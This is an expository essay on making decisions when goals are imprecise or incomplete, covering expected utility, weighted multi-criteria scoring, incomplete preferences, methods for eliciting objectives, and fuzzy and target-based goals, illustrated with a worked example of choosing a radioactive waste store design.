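# Making decisions when the goal is vague, uncertain or partly wrong

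## What it means for a goal to be imprecise or inaccurate

Decision theory studies how to choose among options whose results differ in value and are often uncertain. Its standard form takes the decision maker's goal as given and exact. Each possible outcome has a number that measures how good it is, and the best option is the one with the highest expected number. Few people or governments can state what they want in that form. A ministry planning a store for radioactive waste may want it to be safe, easy for later generations to undo, and not too expensive, without knowing how much safety it would give up to save a given amount of money.

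A goal like the ministry's is imprecise because several exact goals fit it, and these may favour different options. Even a precise goal can be inaccurate, because the ministry may leave out something it cares about or write down a target that does not match what it wants. The two faults need different remedies, and a method that copes well with an imprecise goal can fail badly on an inaccurate one.

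### Expected utility and additive scores

A utility function gives each outcome a number, its utility, so that better outcomes have higher numbers. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the products:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker's first choice is to stay dry with free hands, the second is to stay dry but carry the umbrella, and the last is to get wet. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of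 the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

The advice therefore depends on how far the middle outcome lies between the worst and the best, not just on how the outcomes rank. The middle outcome lies halfway up from the worst to the best with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, but only a third of the way up with 8, 4 and 2. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst, so carrying it is better only if "dry but encumbered" lies more than 0.4 of the way up. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, preserves these proportions, so analysts can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100 without changing the advice.

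March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, described rational choice as two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. In the formula above, the probabilities are the first guess and the utilities are the second. By 1978, twenty years of behavioural research had changed how theorists treated the guess about consequences, but research on the guess about preferences was more recent.

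Most practical decisions involve several objectives, an objective being one thing the decision maker wants more or less of. The usual method scores each option on each objective and adds up the scores, each multiplied by a weight:

V(option) = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ

The weights are zero or more and sum to 1. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British public-sector decisions, calls weighted scoring compensatory because a good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another. Suppose one flat scores 80 for size and 20 for its commute, and a smaller flat scores 40 and 70. With equal weights, the smaller flat scores higher overall, by 55 to 50. With a weight of 0.7 on size, the larger flat scores higher, by 62 to 49. The larger flat comes out ahead whenever the weight on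 size is above 5/9.

A weight measures how much a move from the worst to the best level of one objective counts against the same move on the others, not how important the objective is in general. Someone may care a great deal about rent, but if the most expensive flat costs only ten euros a month more than the cheapest, rent deserves very little weight in that choice. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* uses the term "swing weighting" for the process that accounts for this gap between the best and worst performers. The additive form also assumes that an extra point on one objective is worth the same whatever the scores on the others. When results are uncertain, the additive score can be used as the utility in the expected-utility formula, as long as it also reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk.

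### Four defects in a goal

A goal can be imprecise because its boundaries are vague. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) imagines someone who wants a tasteful flat and cares about no finer distinction than tasteful or not. A series of flats runs from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, each differing from the next by something as slight as one ornate door handle. No single door handle makes the difference between tacky and tasteful, so the flat-hunter is indifferent between any two neighbours but strictly prefers the last flat to the first. No utility function can represent these preferences, because indifference between neighbours would require every flat to have the same utility, including the first and last. A ministry that wants waste to remain "retrievable" has the same difficulty, since no particular cost or number of years marks the point where waste stops being retrievable.

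*Unknown weights.* Each desire may be exact on its own, while nothing determines how much of one to give up for another. Thoma's flat-hunter can measure floor area, commuting time and distance to open country, but has no rate for trading one against another. Simple rules of thumb do not solve this problem. For example, Flat C is small, with a medium commute and nature close by; Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute and nature far off; Flat E is large, with a long commute and nature at a medium distance. Someone who counts advantages will prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and surroundings, and C to E for its commute and surroundings. These preferences form a cycle, so no flat is best. Additive scores cannot produce such cycles, but they require the missing weights. Thoma argues that attitudes to risk can be unsettled in the same way.

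A goal can leave out objectives that matter. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) criticised AI planning research for giving planning programs only a condition to achieve. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes that satisfy this goal still differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many without bananas, so a plan made only to get bananas can achieve its goal and still turn out badly.

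*Misstatement.* A list of objectives can be complete and still describe one of them wrongly. This often happens when an analyst optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The Government Analysis Function suggests distance to the nearest trunk road as a possible proxy for good transport connections. A site beside a trunk road but miles from a junction would score perfectly and be hard to reach. For a waste store, an analyst might measure safety by the radiation dose to the public over the first thousand years, when the country wants protection for as long as the waste is dangerous. Both measures are already precise, so making them more precise would not correct the error.

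### Whether the true goal is among the candidates

A goal is imprecise when its boundaries are vague or its weights are unknown, and inaccurate when it leaves out objectives or contains misstatements. The distinction is sharper in terms of the feasible set, which holds all the weights or utility functions that fit what the decision maker has said so far. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, build such a set from partial statements about which results are better than others and which improvements are larger than others.

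If a goal is imprecise but not inaccurate, the feasible set contains the true utility function. Any conclusion that holds for every function in the set therefore holds for the true one, and each further truthful answer removes candidates without removing the true function. If the goal is inaccurate, the true function may be outside the set, and then neither guarantee holds.

Suppose the flat-hunter considers only size and commute, and is sure that size deserves a weight between 0.6 and 0.8. The larger flat wins at every weight in that range. But it is above a nightclub, and the flat-hunter also wants quiet and forgot to mention it. Suppose the larger flat scores 0 for quiet and the smaller one 90, and the true weights are 0.5 for size, 0.2 for commute and 0.3 for quiet. The smaller flat now wins by 61 to 44. The flat-hunter was still right about size and commute, because their true weights,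 rescaled to sum to 1, are about 0.71 and 0.29, well inside the stated range. More questions about those two weights would only have increased confidence in the wrong flat.

In an exchange that opens the 1988 reprint of *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, a student asks for evidence that decision theory improves decisions. March replies that the case rests mainly on theorems, which hold if the situation is correctly specified and the procedure correctly applied, and on clients' willingness to pay for the service. An inaccurate goal violates the condition that the situation be correctly specified.

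Whether a goal is imprecise or inaccurate also depends on how much it claims. Wellman and Doyle define a goal as something that makes an outcome at least as good, other things being equal. Under this definition, "have bananas" is true of the monkey but imprecise, because it ranks two outcomes only when they are alike in every other respect. It would be false if it meant that any outcome with bananas beats any outcome without them. A decision maker can often turn an inaccurate goal into an imprecise one by claiming less, for instance by allowing some weight for objectives that nobody has named yet. This leaves a larger feasible set and fewer firm conclusions.

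There may be no true utility function. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person ought to have exact preferences, but denies it follows that anyone already has a particular set of them. If nothing in the flat-hunter's desires fixes the exchange rate between floor area and commuting time, several ways of fixing it are equally permissible, and an economist who reports one of them as the person's real interest has made it up. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, likewise distinguish people who cannot rank two alternatives from people who have a full ranking that others only partly know. The mathematics is the same for both, but further questions help to create a weight in the first case and uncover an existing one in the second. Where no single true function exists, the feasible set should contain every permissible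 way of making the goal exact, and a goal is inaccurate if it excludes any of them.

### Why past choices cannot supply the goal

Economists usually infer people's utility functions from their choices rather than asking for them. Thoma explains that this works well when choices are consistent, stable over time and unaffected by irrelevant features of the setting. It also requires choices to observe, and a country building its first store for long-lived waste has never made that decision before.

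It may have a record of related decisions, but those usually involve different trade-offs. If an agency chose site X over site Y in the past, and chose in line with its goal, the choice puts one constraint on its weights:

w₁ × (X₁ − Y₁) + w₂ × (X₂ − Y₂) + … ≥ 0

Here X₁ is the score of site X on objective 1, and so on. Suppose the agency has chosen many landfill sites that differed in safety and cost but were all equally hard to undo. The term for reversibility is then zero in every constraint. Even if the record of choices were long enough to determine the exact ratio of the safety weight to the cost weight, it would be as consistent with a reversibility weight of 0.05 as with one of 0.6. The agency also can't safely apply the ratio it does know to choosing a waste store, because a weight refers to a move from worst to best, and the gap between a good landfill and a mediocre one differs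 from the gap between a waste store that holds for a hundred thousand years and one that leaks.

The guess about future preferences that March describes adds a further difficulty. Most of the people who live with the store will not have chosen it, and those who did may come to want something else once they have experience of it. Even with a perfect record of past choices, people would still have to guess future preferences. For a decision without precedent, the goal has to come from thinking about what matters and asking people questions, and it will usually be incomplete.

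### Incomplete preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that someone's preferences among lotteries (options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities) meet four conditions if and only if the person maximises the expected value of a single utility function. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those among the three flats. Independence requires that the person's ranking of two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity is a technical condition that excludes sudden jumps.

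Preferences are incomplete when some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equally good. In *Comparative Incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2020) give the example of a patient choosing between a treatment with an expected 20 more years of life at 70 percent quality and one with 15 years at 90 percent. Many patients would have trouble saying which they prefer. Karni and Vierø also quote the economist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal.

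Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a utility theory that does not assume a person can rank every pair of options. Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, reported that one of the theorems was false as first stated and repaired it with stronger assumptions. The theory supplies a single utility function that respects every preference the person does have. As Evren (2012) notes in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, the person never prefers another available option to one that maximises such a function. But the function also ranks pairs that the person does not rank, so nobody can tell from the function alone which pairs the person is undecided about.

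Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok removed that limitation in 2004 by using a whole set of utility functions. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, restate their theorem. If the possible prizes form a compact set (any finite list qualifies), then preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, along with the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself, exactly when there is a compact set 𝒰 of continuous utility functions such that

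p is at least as good as q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q) for every U in 𝒰

One option is preferred to another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value and at least one gives it a higher value. If two functions rank the options in opposite orders, neither option is preferred. When a single function is enough to represent the preferences, they are complete and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Hara and colleagues compare the decision maker to a group of ordinary expected-utility maximisers who rank one lottery above another only when they are unanimous.

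The umbrella example shows how lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Suppose the walker finds both sets of utilities, 10, 5, 0 and 8, 4, 2, acceptable. Taking the umbrella is better by 5 to 4 on the first set, and leaving it is better by 4.4 to 4 on the second, so the walker has no preference between the two acts. Suppose the walker is then offered a slightly lighter umbrella, worth 0.1 more on either set. An indifferent walker would take it. This walker still has no preference, because taking the umbrella is better by 5.1 to 4 on the first set and leaving it is better by 4.4 to 4.1 on the second. Treating undecided people as indifferent and tossing a coin for them would therefore misdescribe what they want.

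The feasible set of utility functions can represent what an analyst has yet to find out about a goal. By the theorem, it can also be a full and exact description of a goal that is itself incomplete.

### A store for radioactive waste

The rest of the discussion uses one example, with invented numbers. A country must choose among four designs for a store of long-lived radioactive waste, and it has three objectives: safety, reversibility (how easily later generations can retrieve the waste or change the plan) and cost saving. Its analysts score each design from 0 to 100 on each objective, where 0 is the worst level the country would consider and 100 is the best it could hope for. They fixed these end points before looking at the designs, so the weights on the objectives keep their meaning if the analysts later remove or add a design.

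| Design | Safety | Reversibility | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 62 | 80 | 45 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 60 |

For the present the scores count as certain and the additive form as correct, so that design A, for example, has the value 90 × w(safety) + 40 × w(reversibility) + 10 × w(cost saving). Ministers, engineers and the communities near the proposed sites have argued about the weights and agree on one thing only: safety counts most and cost saving least. With ties allowed, that agreement amounts to

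w(safety) ≥ w(reversibility) ≥ w(cost saving) ≥ 0, with the three weights summing to 1

Weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 satisfy these conditions, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The feasible set contains both, and every other combination that follows the order. The country has no earlier waste store to learn from, and it has to pick a design.

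## Finding the objectives when there is no precedent

The analysts in the waste example could identify their three objectives only by asking people, who may have forgotten a fourth. Experiments suggest that people who list their objectives without help leave out a large share of them. Decision analysts have a procedure for drawing up the list.

### Value-focused thinking

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* set out a procedure that begins with objectives and leaves options until later. Keeney (2021) argues that nobody can create good options without first understanding what "good" means for the decision at hand. Most people instead start from an option and ask whether it would solve the problem, which he calls alternative-focused decision-making.

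The decision maker starts by listing wishes and worries. When Keeney interviewed executives at a software company, he first asked about their hopes and plans in general, then what the company wanted for its customers, its shareholders, society and the executives themselves. For a waste store, the groups would include construction workers, the people living nearby and people living there in a thousand years. *Problem structuring* (Eden and Ackermann, 2013) draws on work with more than 250 organisations and advises against taking published goals too seriously. It looks for goals in the issues managers are busy with, because something is only an issue if it threatens an outcome that somebody wants. Some goals found this way are negative. A school's managers would not normally list "keep drug taking under control" as an aim, but they may add it once drugs become a problem.

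Next, the analyst separates ends from means by asking why each item matters. Thick steel canisters matter because they keep out water, which could carry radioactive material from the waste into wells and make people ill. Most people would say that illness matters in itself, so preventing it is an end. The same words can express an end for one person and a means for another. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of "increase my knowledge", which some students want for its own sake and others only for a higher salary. Means are useful for thinking up new designs, but only ends belong in the score. If canister thickness and safety each had a weight, a design with thick canisters would get credit twice for the same benefit.

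The analyst then arranges the ends in a hierarchy, splitting each broad end into parts until people can measure every part, as *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes. "Safety" might split into the health of workers during construction, the health of the public while the store is open, and the health of the public after it closes.

Finally, each end needs a measure. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, list five properties of a good one:

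- Unambiguous: a given level means the same thing to everyone. "Low risk" fails.
- Comprehensive: the measure covers the whole range of results that matter. A radiation dose that counts only the first thousand years fails.
- Direct: it describes the result people care about. The number of safety inspections fails.
- Operational: analysts can get the figures, and decision makers can trade them off against other objectives. Deaths over the next hundred thousand years may fail, because nobody can estimate them well.
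- Understandable: the people deciding know what a level means. A dose in millisieverts fails for most residents and many ministers.

These properties can conflict. The number of deaths over the whole life of the waste is a direct measure that anyone can understand, but dose over a shorter period is easier to estimate. The analyst may have to accept a measure that is weak in one respect.

### How much people leave out

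The procedure relies on people being able to say what they want. Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested this on business students making decisions that mattered to them. The students first wrote down every objective they thought relevant. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. Any ticked item without a match was an objective they recognised but had failed to come up with themselves.

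Two of the studies were about choosing a business school, which the students had already done. In the other, first-year students were looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think, got a reminder halfway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

| Decision | Students in the analysis | Objectives ticked | Already on own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
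| Full-time MBA | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, students in all three studies missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later ticked, and the extra week did not help. Many of the missing objectives were important. Among the full-time students, 10 percent had not written down the objective they ranked first, and 71 percent had missed at least one of their top five. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and their figures were 35 and 79 percent. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to objectives they had produced and 6.8 to those they had only recognised. They gave 2.9 to a decoy the researchers had added, so they were not rating everything highly.

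Bond and colleagues also report Keeney's interviews with executives at Seagate Technology, then the world's largest maker of disc drives. Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted common objectives for the combined business. Keeney spoke to 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. Each executive had named between 8 and 23 of the objectives, on average 36 percent of the list.

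The estimated share of objectives that students missed could be too low or too high. It could be too low because some students matched their own words to the master list generously. One counted "a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for opportunities to meet senior managers, which made that student's list look more complete than it was. It could be too high because the researchers did not separate ends from means. The internship list included "enhances my resume", "is at a well-recognized/respected company" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and a student who wrote only the last had arguably captured the point of all three. Students may therefore have missed well below half of the ends. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

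### Which prompts help

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) investigated why people miss objectives and tried several remedies. They reanalysed the earlier data and found that students missed many objectives even in the category they covered best, and covered other categories much less well. In one study, students produced 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If categories had made no difference, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

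Students who saw four sample objectives before starting failed to list an average of 10.8 objectives that they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The samples probably fixed their attention on similar items. Category headings at the start led students to write more lines, but they still missed an average of 7.9 objectives.

A second attempt worked better, as long as students believed their first list was incomplete. In the largest experiment, 295 students listed an average of about 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six instructions. Five of the instructions included a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt.

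| Instruction for the second attempt | Average number added | Share of students adding any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

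Students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones, at 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9. Counting lines probably exaggerates the gain, since someone told to add nine objectives may split one into two. In a smaller experiment with doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, 4.5 extra lines corresponded to only 2.9 new items on the master list.

Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their objectives alone, then try to double the list, and only then look at other people's lists. In a group, everyone should do this before any discussion, because hearing others' ideas can draw people away from their own. The group then combines the lists. Few of the objectives need to enter the final score. Of 30, perhaps 19 would help create options and 5 would go into the formal comparison.

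### Whether questioning finds values or builds them

A student who ticks "diversity of students" on a master list may have wanted it all along and forgotten it, or may have started wanting it on reading the words. Researchers disagree about which happens more often. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic illustrates the dispute with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them and the second calls them as they are, so both assume that a pitch is a ball or a strike before they call it. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic mostly agrees with the third umpire about values in complex and unfamiliar decisions, and thinks people construct them while answering.

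His main evidence is that people give different answers to equivalent questions. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino a pair of bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each was worth 9 chips on average. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own version, hoping to discredit the finding, and got the same pattern.

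Another experiment involved a trade-off closer to that of a waste store. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67 percent took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Only 4 percent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

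Preference reversals disappeared in some market experiments, which can be cited as evidence that people hold values before anyone asks about them. Slovic reports that this took repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps people have stable values and need practice in reporting them, but people in a country building its first waste store have had no such practice.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, take a position between the two. They think people hold strong values about things like clean air, but not as sums of money. In one study they cite, people compared the social seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The groups gave almost identical multiples. A death from alcohol, for example, was 0.91 times as bad as the larger loss and 0.89 times as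 bad as the smaller. The groups agreed closely on how the deaths compared with each other, but the dollar values they implied differed a hundredfold. If waste stores are similar, people may care about safety and reversibility before an analyst arrives, without knowing how much of one they would trade for the other.

A questioner who believes that people already hold the values being asked about should influence them as little as possible, using neutral wording and treating conflicting answers as measurement error. But if people form their values while answering, no wording is neutral, and the questioner has to help them form those values well. Gregory and colleagues compare the questioner to an architect rather than an archaeologist, and recommend breaking a complex value into its parts before asking for an overall judgement. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist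 Approach*, adds that the questioner should find out how definite the answers are, so that officials don't rely on them too heavily. Helping people form values also gives the questioner power. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean's warning that doctors who help patients form preferences must do so consciously and avoid dominating them.

Bond and colleagues' advice to make one's own list before seeing any other suits both views. It gives people a chance to recall objectives they had forgotten, and it limits how much the master list can plant ideas in their minds. Both views also give a reason to ask people about their objectives in more than one way. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on West German energy policy in which the values citizens gave in formal questioning conflicted substantially with those they gave informally. The participants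 wanted to resolve the conflicts and were able to. When an intuitive ranking and a calculated one disagree, the cause may be a faulty intuition, a wrong weight or a missing objective.

### What one omission does to the waste store

With safety ranked first, reversibility second and cost saving last, the analysts could drop design D without asking anything more about weights. B beats D by 12 points on safety and 20 on reversibility. It trails by 15 on cost saving, but cost saving counts no more than reversibility, so B scores higher under every weighting that fits this ranking (it dominates D).

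Suppose residents near the proposed sites point out that nobody has asked whether they would accept the store. Gregory traces many stalled environmental projects partly to a refusal to recognise how many kinds of value are at stake. The analysts ask why acceptance matters. If it matters only because protests cause expensive delays, it is a means to saving money and already counts under cost. The ministers answer that no community should have to host a store it has rejected, so acceptance is an end in itself. They rank it second, between safety and reversibility. On acceptance, design A scores 20, B scores 60, C scores 80 and D scores 95.

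The table compares the results for two sets of weights that fit the new ranking. Where acceptance is left out, the other weights keep their proportions and again sum to 1.

| Design | Safety, acceptance and reversibility 1/3 each | Same, without acceptance | Safety and acceptance 1/2 each | Same, without acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 65 | 55 | 90 |
| B | 67.3 | 71 | 61 | 62 |
| C | 66.7 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
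| D | 68.3 | 55 | 72.5 | 50 |

When the top three objectives weigh one third each, D is the best design, but it comes last if the analysts forget acceptance. The country would then build B and lose only one point. When safety and acceptance weigh half each, forgetting acceptance would lead the country to choose A, which is worth 20 points less than C. The loss could be far larger if a computer searched through thousands of designs with the same objective missing.

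B was the best design when safety and reversibility shared all the weight, but under the new ranking at least one of C and D always does as well or better. A weighted average of their scores, with 60 percent of the weight on C, equals B on safety and is 26 points higher on acceptance, 26 lower on reversibility and 33 higher on cost saving. Since acceptance counts at least as much as reversibility, this average never falls below B overall, and the better of C and D always scores at least as high as the average.

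As with the flat above the nightclub, asking more questions about the original weights would not have revealed the missing objective. The analysts should therefore keep D as an option until they have tested the list of objectives. To test it, they should ask people to add to it, consult those who will live with the store, and check whether anyone still prefers D after seeing its scores. Anyone who does may have an objective in mind that isn't on the list.

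## Writing a vague aim in a form that can be computed

A list of objectives may be complete and still consist of phrases like "safe enough", "retrievable" and "not too expensive". Before analysts can compare designs, someone has to turn these phrases into numbers, or at least a ranking. The main methods for doing this require different input from the decision maker and do not all lead to the same choice of waste store. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples use only the three original objectives and leave out acceptance.

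### Hard cut-offs

The simplest form is a minimum level for each objective. If the ministers require at least 60 for safety, 50 for reversibility and 40 for cost saving, designs B and C pass and A and D fail, but the minimums do not rank B against C. If the ministers then raise the minimums for safety to 65 and reversibility to 60, every design fails, and the minimums do not show which failure is least serious. Wellman and Doyle criticised the goals in AI planning programs for both faults. They instead treat meeting a goal as an improvement when other things are equal, but this settles few real choices because options seldom differ in only one respect.

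Cut-offs suit requirements that have an exact threshold, such as a legal limit on radiation dose. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that government contractors often have exact specifications to meet, whereas commercial firms usually have to guess what their customers will accept. When the limit is known but the results are uncertain, analysts can rank designs by their probability of meeting it. A cut-off invented only to make "safe" computable is harder to defend, because if it is set at 60, a design scoring 59.9 fails and one scoring 60 passes, though nobody thinks the difference matters.

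### Fuzzy goals

Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-making in a fuzzy environment*, allowed an outcome to meet a goal partly. A fuzzy goal gives each outcome a grade from 0, when it does not meet the goal at all, to 1, when it meets the goal fully. Constraints get grades in the same way. An option's overall grade is the lowest of its grades, and the best option is the one with the highest overall grade. Using the lowest grade reflects the idea that a store has to be safe *and* reversible *and* affordable, so it satisfies the whole list only as well as it satisfies the worst item.

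For each objective, the ministers need to name the level at which satisfaction starts and the level at which it is complete. Suppose satisfaction rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as safety goes from 50 to 90, reversibility from 40 to 80, and cost saving from 0 to 60. Design B scores 62 on safety, so its satisfaction grade for safety is (62 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.30.

| Design | Safety | Reversibility | Cost saving | Lowest grade | Product of grades |
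|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When each store is judged by its lowest grade, B beats C by 0.30 to 0.25. But if satisfaction with safety starts at 60 instead of 50, B's safety grade falls to 0.07 and C wins. C's safety grade also falls, to 0.33, but its lowest grade is still the 0.25 for reversibility. C wins as soon as the starting point passes about 52.7, so ministers who cannot say whether it should be 50 or 53 have not yet settled which store they prefer.

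A slope that lowers the grade slightly with each ornate door handle doesn't fit Thoma's series of flats. It would give the flat-hunter a slight preference between neighbouring flats, which Thoma's example rules out. The slope also has sharp ends, which someone has to choose.

Another objection is that the grades have no clear meaning. Nobody can observe that a store is "0.30 safe", and it isn't obvious why 0.30 for safety should beat 0.25 for reversibility. The minimum rule also depends only on the worst grade. Suppose a variant of B kept its safety score of 62 but scored only 70 for reversibility and 30 for cost saving. Its grades would be 0.30, 0.75 and 0.50, so it would tie with B despite being worse on two objectives and better on none. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, warns that because of such cases the rule should be used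 with "extreme care, if at all".

Defenders can answer that the minimum rule uses only the order of the grades, so squaring every grade in the table would leave B ahead of C. The ministers therefore don't have to defend 0.30 as a quantity. They only have to defend the judgement that B's safety is more satisfactory than C's reversibility, which they can discuss. A second rule can break ties by comparing the next-lowest grades, which would put B above its cheapened version. The approach remains popular, and *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) covers fuzzy versions of dozens of decision methods. Another reply is to treat the grades as probabilities, which gives them a meaning they lacked.

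### Targets whose level is uncertain

Suppose a licensing authority will pass or fail the store on safety, and the ministers think any pass mark between 50 and 90 is equally likely. A design that scores 62 then has a 0.30 chance of passing, which is the same number as B's fuzzy grade but is now the probability of an event.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that ordinary utility functions can be read in this way. Take a utility function that never falls as outcomes improve, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. It then has the mathematical form of a cumulative probability, so U(x) can stand for the chance that an uncertain target T is no higher than x. If T is independent of the option's result X, then

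EU(option) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T)

Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as maximising the chance of meeting the target. For the walker with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a 0.5 chance of being good enough, while leaving the umbrella at home has a 0.4 chance. Bordley and LiCalzi proved that the equivalence also holds for Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, which uses the person's own probabilities. We cannot tell from someone's choices whether they are maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting a target.

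The equivalence lets analysts ask what level of safety might turn out to be necessary, which is easier than explaining utility to the ministers. They can then draw a curve of how likely each level is. The shape of the curve also determines the attitude to risk. If low targets are the most likely, each further improvement adds less to the chance of success, so the decision maker is risk-averse. If the likely targets cluster around the present position, the decision maker avoids risk for gains and seeks it for losses, a pattern psychologists have often observed.

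If the store must meet all three targets and they are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each one. That chance is 0.225 for B and 0.125 for C. This result also depends on where the safety range starts, but C overtakes B only when the range starts at 58, rather than 52.7.

The minimum rule can also apply under this reading. Suppose the authority is either strict about everything or lenient about everything, so that the three targets rise and fall together. A design that meets the target on which it is weakest will then meet the others, so its chance of complete success equals its lowest grade. The choice between the minimum and the product therefore depends on how the targets are related. If the ministers do not know how they are related, B's chance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.30 and C's anywhere from 0 to 0.25, so B may not be ahead of C.

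A waste store may not need to meet every target. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of a house that is worth buying if it has a reasonable price, or both a good location and adequate facilities. They suggest drawing such conditions as a tree, as engineers do when they work out how failed parts can make a machine fail. Bordley and Kirkwood make the same comparison in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* (2004), using systems that need every part to work and systems that need only one. If the store has to be safe and *either* reversible *or* cheap, and the targets are independent, C's chance of success is 0.50 and B's is 0.30, which reverses the choice made when the store had to meet all three targets.

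The additive score can also be interpreted as a probability. If each objective's score is the chance of meeting its target, the weighted sum is the chance of satisfying a judge who will check only one objective, where each weight is the probability that the judge checks that objective.

Targets can help a group find out what it disagrees about. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, three executives put the lowest acceptable profit at 8 to 12 percent, 9 to 11 percent, and 10 to 14 percent. Suppose each considers all levels within their range equally likely, and a plan will yield 10.5 percent. The executives would give the plan chances of 0.625, 0.75 and 0.125 of being acceptable. If they are all estimating one target for the firm, they can average these figures to get 0.5, and they can ask each other for evidence. If each has a personal target and the plan must satisfy everyone, the chances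 multiply (assuming independence) to about 0.06. The executives' utility functions look the same in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss.

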